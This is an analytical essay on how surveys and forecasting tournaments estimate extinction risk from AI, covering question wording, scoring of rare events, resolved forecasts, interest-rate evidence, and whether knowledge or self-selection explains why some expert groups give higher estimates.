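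Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that small probabilities are hard to study because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris's institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test those forecasters in simulated worlds with known answers. It was also testing new ways to ask about such probabilities, and one method it could try was asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

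Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has led an experiment on which formats produce the most accurate answers. Researchers can check answers about deaths from lightning or bee stings against real statistics. Karger said in 2024 that some formats had done better among the first few hundred people, but that the result might not hold up. Even if it does, a format that works for bee stings might fail for extinction, because there are no statistics on extinction for people to recall.

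### Four questions for AI researchers

Grace's group, AI Impacts, tested the effect of wording more directly in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by randomly giving each person one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Almost everyone also answered a fourth question under the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table combines figures from both versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

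| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, once machines do every task better | 5% | 9% | 38% |

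Researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than to extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because the second possibility includes the first. Chance would produce a difference in means this large less than one time in 100, and the same pattern had appeared in 2022. The median doubled, but that probably exaggerates the effect, because people prefer round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people answer differently.

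Adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median estimate at 5%. The researchers who answered may have expected most of the risk to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

For the fourth question, people divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They had to assume that such powerful AI will exist, which should raise the risk if anything, but their mean for the extremely bad outcome was only 9%. People may give a bad outcome less probability when they have to take it away from better outcomes.

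Wording had a much larger effect on when the researchers expected such machines. Some gave the probability that the machines would be feasible within certain numbers of years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached certain levels, and their answers implied an even chance within 17 years. Combining both groups gives an even chance by 2047. But when AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when it asked about tasks. If researchers' expectations about timing are this unstable, their estimates of the risk by a particular date probably are too.

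These results describe what researchers thought in October 2023, when they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025.

Writers often shorten the 5% to "a 5% chance of extinction", which is misleading. As AI Impacts acknowledges, nobody can tell how much of it refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment, and some researchers mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. The 5% therefore can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction by 2100.

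According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers of the Harvard event used the first of AI Impacts' questions but added a bracketed note containing the word "unimpeded", which may have made people imagine AI development without new safeguards. They also gave ranges as answer options, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range. The width of that range can't explain the difference from the researchers' answers, since even its lower end is eight times the researchers' median.

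### How many deaths count

Nuclear surveys use very different death tolls. The table compares the institute's 2024 nuclear survey, which provides the first row, with its 2022 tournament.

| Event | Deadline | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people | 2100 | 8% | 4% |
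| Nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The first two rows have different deadlines. If the risk is constant from year to year, 8% by 2100 is equivalent to about 2.4% by 2045, and 4% to about 1.2%. On that assumption, the superforecasters in 2022 thought 800 million deaths about as likely as the superforecasters in 2024 thought 10 million. The experts' estimate for 10 million deaths was only about twice as high as for 800 million.

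A much larger difference would be reasonable. If deaths from nuclear war followed the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological attacks, raising the minimum death toll 80-fold would make a war that deadly about a ninth as likely. The two surveys had different participants, and those in 2022 may have expected most of the risk to come after 2045. But people may also have a general sense of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is and barely adjust it for the number of deaths.

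The threshold for extinction may be even harder to imagine. One reader of Morris's post calculated that falling to 5,000 people, the cutoff for extinction, means losing 99.99994% of humanity, and suspected that many forecasters were thinking of a loss of 99% to 99.99%. A loss of 99.99% would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the cutoff. The tournament had no questions about losses between 10% of humanity and nearly everyone. The reader suggested adding some so that forecasters would have to think about each further step.

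### Naming the causes

People can also give a higher estimate when a question lists the ways an event could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, which depends on how much evidence it brings to mind. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is:

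P(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose "human extinction" has a support of 1 and "humanity survives" has a support of 49. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If the question instead names the causes, AI might have a support of 0.8, war 0.6, a pandemic 0.6 and anything else 0.5. These add up to 2.5, so the judged probability rises to 2.5/(2.5 + 49), or about 5%. The event is the same, but the list reminds people of possibilities that the phrase "human extinction" did not bring to mind.

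This is the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008. The AI researchers' answers about losing control may be a related case, since asking about one cause led to a higher estimate than asking about all of them. Dividing an event into steps that must all happen, as Carlsmith did, tends to lower the estimate.

The tournament shows no clear sign of an unpacking effect. The experts' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens add up to about 4.6%, less than their 6% median for extinction from any cause. This is weak evidence against the effect, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the tournament had already made participants think about most of these causes.

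A simple remedy is to tell people what their answers imply. Another reader of Morris's post gave the example of someone who puts the risk from all biological causes at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8%. A researcher could point out that natural pandemics would then account for 80% of the biological risk, and ask whether the person wants to change either number.

### Gaps that wording can explain

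Wording and format could account for much of the difference between separate surveys. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% in the tournament's survey and about 15% in Rethink Priorities' survey. That gap is far smaller than the effect of asking the same sample twice, although the two surveys also reached different people.

The groups in the tournament disagreed even though everyone answered the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

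| Group | Median | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biosecurity experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' interval overlaps with the superforecasters', so some of the gap between them may be due to chance. The other two expert groups gave clearly higher estimates than the superforecasters.

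The same question can still affect two groups differently. If experts find tiny probabilities harder to judge than superforecasters do, their estimates will fall too slowly as the event becomes less likely. The nuclear weapons results fit this explanation, since the experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe but seven times as high for extinction. Trying the odds format on both groups would show how much of the wider gap on extinction comes from difficulty with small numbers.

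Difficulty with small numbers is much less likely to explain the disagreement about AI. The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate. Someone who can't tell 0.01% from 0.0001% might write 1% for either, but would have little reason to write 12%.

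## Whether the estimates can be checked for accuracy

People can only observe years in which humanity survives, so the record barely helps them tell a high estimate of extinction risk from a low one. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of surviving twenty years is 0.99^20, or 82%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999^20, or 98%. Surviving twenty years therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1, and it would take about 330 years of survival to favour it by 20 to 1.

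### Scoring rare events

Forecasting tournaments usually score people by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast, so lower is better. Lower is also better on a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Forecast | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
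|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| No catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |

If no disaster occurs, the two squared errors differ by about 0.0001. Giving an election winner a 60% chance instead of 50% reduces the squared error by 0.09, about 900 times as much. In a forecaster's combined score, one election forecast could therefore outweigh hundreds of forecasts about rare disasters.

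The logarithmic score separates the forecasts more clearly, but most of the difference appears only if the catastrophe happens. It also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who answers 0% for an event that then happens, and six superforecasters answered 0% for extinction from AI. But nobody would survive extinction to score the forecasts, so the lower half of the table could never be used for it. In the upper half, where no catastrophe happens, always answering 0% earns the best possible score under either rule.

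Forecasts of rare disasters that leave survivors are easier to score, but only in large numbers. If 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% for each would score better than one who correctly said 1%.

### The forecasts that have come due

Researchers can check whether people who disagree about extinction differ in accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

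In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

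But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

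Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
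| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of the four results by itself favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by 2 or 4 to 1. The results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models would improve all four. The combined figure is therefore probably closer to 2 or 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but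 more accurate on climate technology.

AI has kept advancing quickly since the Olympiad result, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. This is further evidence that the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI progress. It is weaker evidence for the experts' estimates of extinction risk, because the superforecasters still put that risk at only 1% when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

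The institute also sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. With only 38 resolved questions, a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, but neither side can currently claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

Karger and colleagues found that participants most convinced of AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The same pattern would also appear if both sides expected similar progress in the short run but disagreed about what much more capable AI would do later.

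Some other forecasters with good track records give higher estimates. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked at forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in a yearly contest, and found that the group Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and Peter Wildeford all put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that ties to particular communities could explain the result.

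More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Predicting other people's answers

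Another indirect check is reciprocal scoring, which the tournament's organisers used for long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

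In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do the modelling too.

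Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who predicted ten outcomes for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, a second competed to match the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On another measure, which covered the full range of outcomes people thought possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

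The questions in that experiment would be settled in less than four weeks, and anyone could look up recent figures, so careful people would tend to reach similar answers. Careful people still disagreed about extinction after months of discussion, so Bob can't work out Anna's answer by doing the modelling himself.

The method also assumes that people's errors mostly cancel out. If they all make the same mistake, it rewards them for repeating it. Suppose the organisers had paid people in 2022 to predict the superforecasters' view of the four AI results. The highest-paid answers would have averaged 9.7%, and someone who knew that rapid progress was likely would have earned more by giving those answers than by giving their own estimates.

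Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so forecasters will probably score better if they take the article into account. Large teams help with facts that others might overlook, but they don't help someone who has correctly accepted an argument that the others have heard and rejected.

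The people in the tournament who best predicted others' answers gave lower risk estimates, but the scoring method alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the group's median estimate is 3% and everyone predicts that others share their own estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% then misses the median by 2.9 percentage points, while someone who believes it is 40% misses by 37. Under a score based on squared distance, the second person's penalty is more than 160 times as large, even if neither knows anything about the actual risk. A score based on orders of magnitude would penalise the first person slightly more, because 0.1% is a thirtieth of the median and 40% is about 13 times the median.

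The tournament collected people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so the prize gave them no direct reason to report the consensus as their own view. But it is in doubt whether the scores should be used to decide whose estimates to trust.

### Whether a set of answers fits together

Some estimates contradict each other, so they can't all be right, whatever happens. For example, catastrophe from losing control of AI can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI in general, but some AI researchers gave it a higher probability. Other contradictions take some arithmetic to find.

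The superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI imply an annual risk about seven times as high after 2050 as before. The estimates are consistent with each other if AI becomes much more dangerous after that date. A superforecaster who now expects very powerful AI by 2040 would have to move some of the risk earlier, or explain why the danger would come so long after the technology arrives.

Another check uses the survey in which participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that advanced AI arrives by 2070. Their answers should satisfy this equation:

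P(extinction) = P(AI arrives) × P(extinction if it arrives) + P(AI doesn't arrive) × P(extinction if it doesn't)

The superforecasters' medians were 0.225% overall and 1% if advanced AI arrives. Someone with those two estimates could give its arrival by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, even if there were no risk without it. For the AI experts, whose medians were 2% and 6%, the limit is 33%. Anyone who holds either pair of estimates and thinks advanced AI is at least as likely as not to arrive by then has to change one of these estimates, though the equation doesn't show which. The two medians in a pair may also come from different people, so a proper check would use each person's own answers.

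Comparing hazards can rule out some explanations for a disagreement. Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war, but the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. A general preference for small numbers can't explain this reversal, because it would lower both of the superforecasters' estimates without changing their order. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 250, so one or both must be wrong by a factor of at least 15. Ord's estimates cover more than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal, since nuclear war could also plausibly leave a civilisation that never recovers.

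Estimates should also be consistent over time. Someone who expects to put the risk at 2% next year should already put it at 2%. So someone who says 1% today and responds correctly to evidence has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10%, because a higher chance would push their average future estimate above 1%. Researchers could follow many people who now say 1% and count how many later reach 10%. If far more than a tenth did, the original estimates were probably too low, although one surprise could raise everyone's estimates at once.

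This test allows large changes. Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in a year, which could happen up to 40% of the time even if the site's users had made no mistake.

Passing all these tests doesn't make an estimate accurate. A person who divided every small probability by ten could remain almost perfectly consistent.

### What interest rates imply about doom

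Investors lose money when their expectations are wrong, so market prices might be better evidence than surveys. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to kill everyone soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high. People who don't expect to be alive in 30 years have little reason to save for then, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to make them very rich also have less reason to save.

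Economists summarise this reasoning in a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, *g* is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

At the end of 2022, the US government's 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI arrives roughly when Ajeya Cotra expected. They gave it a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising economic growth to 30%. The model produced a real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI never arrives. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or the market was badly wrong. In the Mercatus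 Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expected.

In the model, interest rates show much more about whether investors expect powerful AI than about whether they expect doom. Changing the chance that AI causes extinction from 0 to 100% raised the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. High rates would therefore not show whether investors expected disaster or abundance.

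Interest rates also can't settle the disagreement in the tournament. In the formula, a constant annual risk of extinction raises the interest rate by about the size of that risk. The domain experts' 6% by 2100 would add about 0.08 percentage points, and the superforecasters' 1% would add about 0.01. These effects are too small to detect, given that the 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would add at least one point to ten-year rates, so interest rates are a serious test only of estimates that predict a high risk in the near future.

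The evidence for the formula is stronger for growth than for mortality. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that real rates tend to rise when forecasters expect faster growth, although changes in those expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. For mortality, they cite evidence that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Evidence about threats to everyone is weak, and the economists' two accounts of it conflict. In their 2023 blog post, they wrote that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but in the paper they wrote that these people saved more.

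Investors may also have no good way to profit from predicting doom. Someone who bets that interest rates will rise makes money only if other investors become worried before the disaster. Paul Christiano has said that he bet against 30-year government bonds, but such a bet would be worthless if AI took over without warning. Chow and colleagues reply that a person who expects doom can borrow now and spend the money before the disaster. But few people can borrow much for 30 years at the government's rate.

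Many traders may never have thought about transformative AI. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a copy of the economists' post, debated whether that would count against the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. One suggested that traders might ignore transformative AI because they couldn't make money by analysing it. If so, low interest rates would be poor evidence that AI is safe or far away.

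Economists also disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the prospect of transformative AI pushes rates up. In a later model by the same economist, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Rates can fall if most of the gains go to people who own risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence that AI progress will be slow. In the models that Chow and colleagues reviewed, a higher risk of extinction still raises rates, but the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors can lower them, because people save for hard times.

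*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around the dates of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors get from holding the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. The simple formula predicts that yields would instead rise if faster AI progress means faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

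In a simple model, the average release would mean that investors had cut their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. If 30 such cuts were permanent and added up, investors must have started with an estimate of at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Investors may instead have lowered their expectations for consumption growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer another interpretation, in which good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. On that view, yields fell for reasons unrelated to the risk of extinction.

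## Whether knowledge or selection explains the differences between groups

Track records and market prices haven't shown whose estimates are better, but it may help to know how people came to hold them. AI safety researchers give much higher estimates of AI risk than other AI researchers do. They may have become worried by studying the subject, or they may study it because they were already worried. If studying it made them worried, other people have a reason to move towards their estimates. If they were worried first, their high estimates mostly reflect who joined the field.

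*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes two mathematicians who got involved in AI safety with different levels of worry. Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he was already very worried that AI could kill everyone. Timothy Gowers had worried more about climate change. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried to be about AI, and he decided at that point to start thinking about it seriously.

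The two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If study raises concern | If concern leads people to study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates when people enter the field | Close to everyone else's | Already high |
| Teaching the arguments to people chosen at random | Their estimates rise | Their estimates barely change |
| Experts' estimates for hazards they don't study | Close to other people's | Often high too, if entrants worry about catastrophes in general |

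Both can be true at once. Someone might enter the field with an estimate of 15% and reach 25% after studying it.

### What AI experts know about safety research

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. 21% knew this idea at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The people who knew it least were the least concerned about catastrophe.

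The link was weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. The differences look larger on some other statements. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off an AI system that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

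Either knowledge or selection could explain a correlation like this. People who can define "radiative forcing" probably worry more about climate change than most, because they have learned how warming works. Belief in astrology is probably also more common among people who can define "rising sign", but that is because believers are the ones who bother to learn the term.

The safety researchers in the sample could alone have produced much of the correlation. There were at most about ten of them, and most came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher than everyone else did, and the other answers had a typical spread, these differences alone would produce a correlation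 of about −0.2, even if knowing the idea made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

It is also unclear which knowledge matters. The most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. People can also accept an argument without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, but fewer than half as many knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

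Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test because it doesn't depend on who chose to study what. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short articles chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three articles, including a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

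This result is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of study, because the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per article, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### How much selection could explain

Selection can produce a large gap even when nobody knows more than anyone else. Suppose AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5%, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7 when converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%. Suppose also that only those with estimates above 10% ever enter AI safety.

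On the log-odds scale, 5% is −2.94 and 10% is −2.20, so about a third of researchers are above the cutoff. The median of that third is 0.97 standard deviations above the overall median:

−2.94 + 0.97 × 1.7 = −1.29

That converts to a probability of about 22%. The median estimate among people entering the field would be more than four times as high as their colleagues', even though they had learned nothing their colleagues didn't know.

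The result depends heavily on the cutoff.

| Only people above this estimate enter | Share of researchers above it | Median of those who enter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 22% |
| 25% | 14% | 39% |

These assumptions are illustrative. Nobody applies a strict cutoff, and people also choose jobs for the salary, the colleagues or the location. But a gradual rule has a similar effect. If few people enter the field, and those who put the odds of catastrophe four times as high are twice as likely to enter, the entrants' median estimate is about 18%.

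Real AI safety leaders give estimates in this range. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median when AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question.

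The similarity between 22% and 25% doesn't show that selection caused the gap between the groups, because studying the arguments could produce the same gap. If learning the arguments multiplied the odds a person gives to catastrophe by a little over six, an estimate of 5% would become 25%.

The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. One critic went further and said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of views, encouraged them to read memos by some of the people most central to that cluster, and then polled them. The critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who are concerned about it, but replied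 that many attendees had considered the questions long before and held a wide range of views.

Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. A broader guest list might have moved the median in either direction, because the missing groups included academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to give lower estimates, and supporters of MIRI and PauseAI, who tend to give higher ones.

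Selection also affects groups with low estimates. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or leave the industry as Jacob Coxon did. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk above 10% and half of those 20 resign, the share of researchers with estimates that high falls from 20% to 11% without anyone changing their mind. Two surveys a month apart could have counted Coxon first as an industry researcher and then as a critic of the industry.

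### Researchers inside and outside the leading companies

Researchers at AI companies have seen AI systems that outsiders haven't, so their views help test whether inside knowledge matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about AI systems that automate AI research, and about an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last one did, until the process no longer needs people.

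Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical about explosive progress. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

The researchers offered several explanations for the divide:

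- **Experience.** A former company researcher said people inside had watched AI improve for years, and had seen earlier arguments about its limits turn out to be false.
- **Selection.** Some company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies.
- **Incentives.** Sceptics said the companies need to impress investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate.
- **Culture.** Company leaders encourage staff to discuss these scenarios. An academic who raises them risks looking like a crackpot.

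Only the first explanation is a reason to think that company researchers know better. People who have left the companies can help separate it from the others, because they keep what they learned but no longer have the same incentives or colleagues. The four former company researchers in the study had mixed views about the path ahead, which gives some support to the other explanations. But four people are far too few to settle the question, and they may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

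The sample was also unusual from the start. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found these 25 through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That share can't be applied to AI researchers in general, since one participant doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

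Events since the interviews give some support to the company researchers. In November 2026, Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that current AI is skilled enough at programming, mathematics and research for repeated self-improvement to seem plausible, and that companies are starting to pursue it. Company researchers may therefore have had better information about the speed of progress. Whether that progress will lead to catastrophe is a separate question, and Conitzer argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

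*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, describes a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. That many signatures show that the concern extends well beyond a few dissidents. But the signatories chose to take part and weren't asked for a probability, so the statement can't be used to estimate what the typical employee believes.

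A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and, according to Tech Brew (2025), concluded that those closest to the technology are more uncertain. The team summarised this as "distance lends enchantment". The survey covered a much wider range of researchers than the 25 interviews, in which most participants had some connection with the subject of self-improving AI.

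### Who answers surveys

A survey can also be misleading if worried people are more likely to answer it. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers, and about 15% took part. The other 85% could have very different views.

Some people refused to take the survey because of its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading them because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

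Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, didn't respond to the survey because she ignores most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract more junior people and those keen to have their voices heard.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered such criticisms in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the researchers paid participants to encourage people with no special interest to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction.

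Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a long-standing fear of AI can't explain the result. Some people who had barely considered the subject may still have skipped the survey because they found the topic silly, but it is hard to see why many would have, since the invitation didn't mention risk.

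Suppose the true median among everyone invited was 1%, with the same spread of 1.7 on the log-odds scale, and selection bias raised it to 5% among respondents. Someone whose estimated odds were ten times as high as another person's would then have to be almost four times as likely to respond. A bias that strong is possible but would be surprising, given how vague the invitation was.

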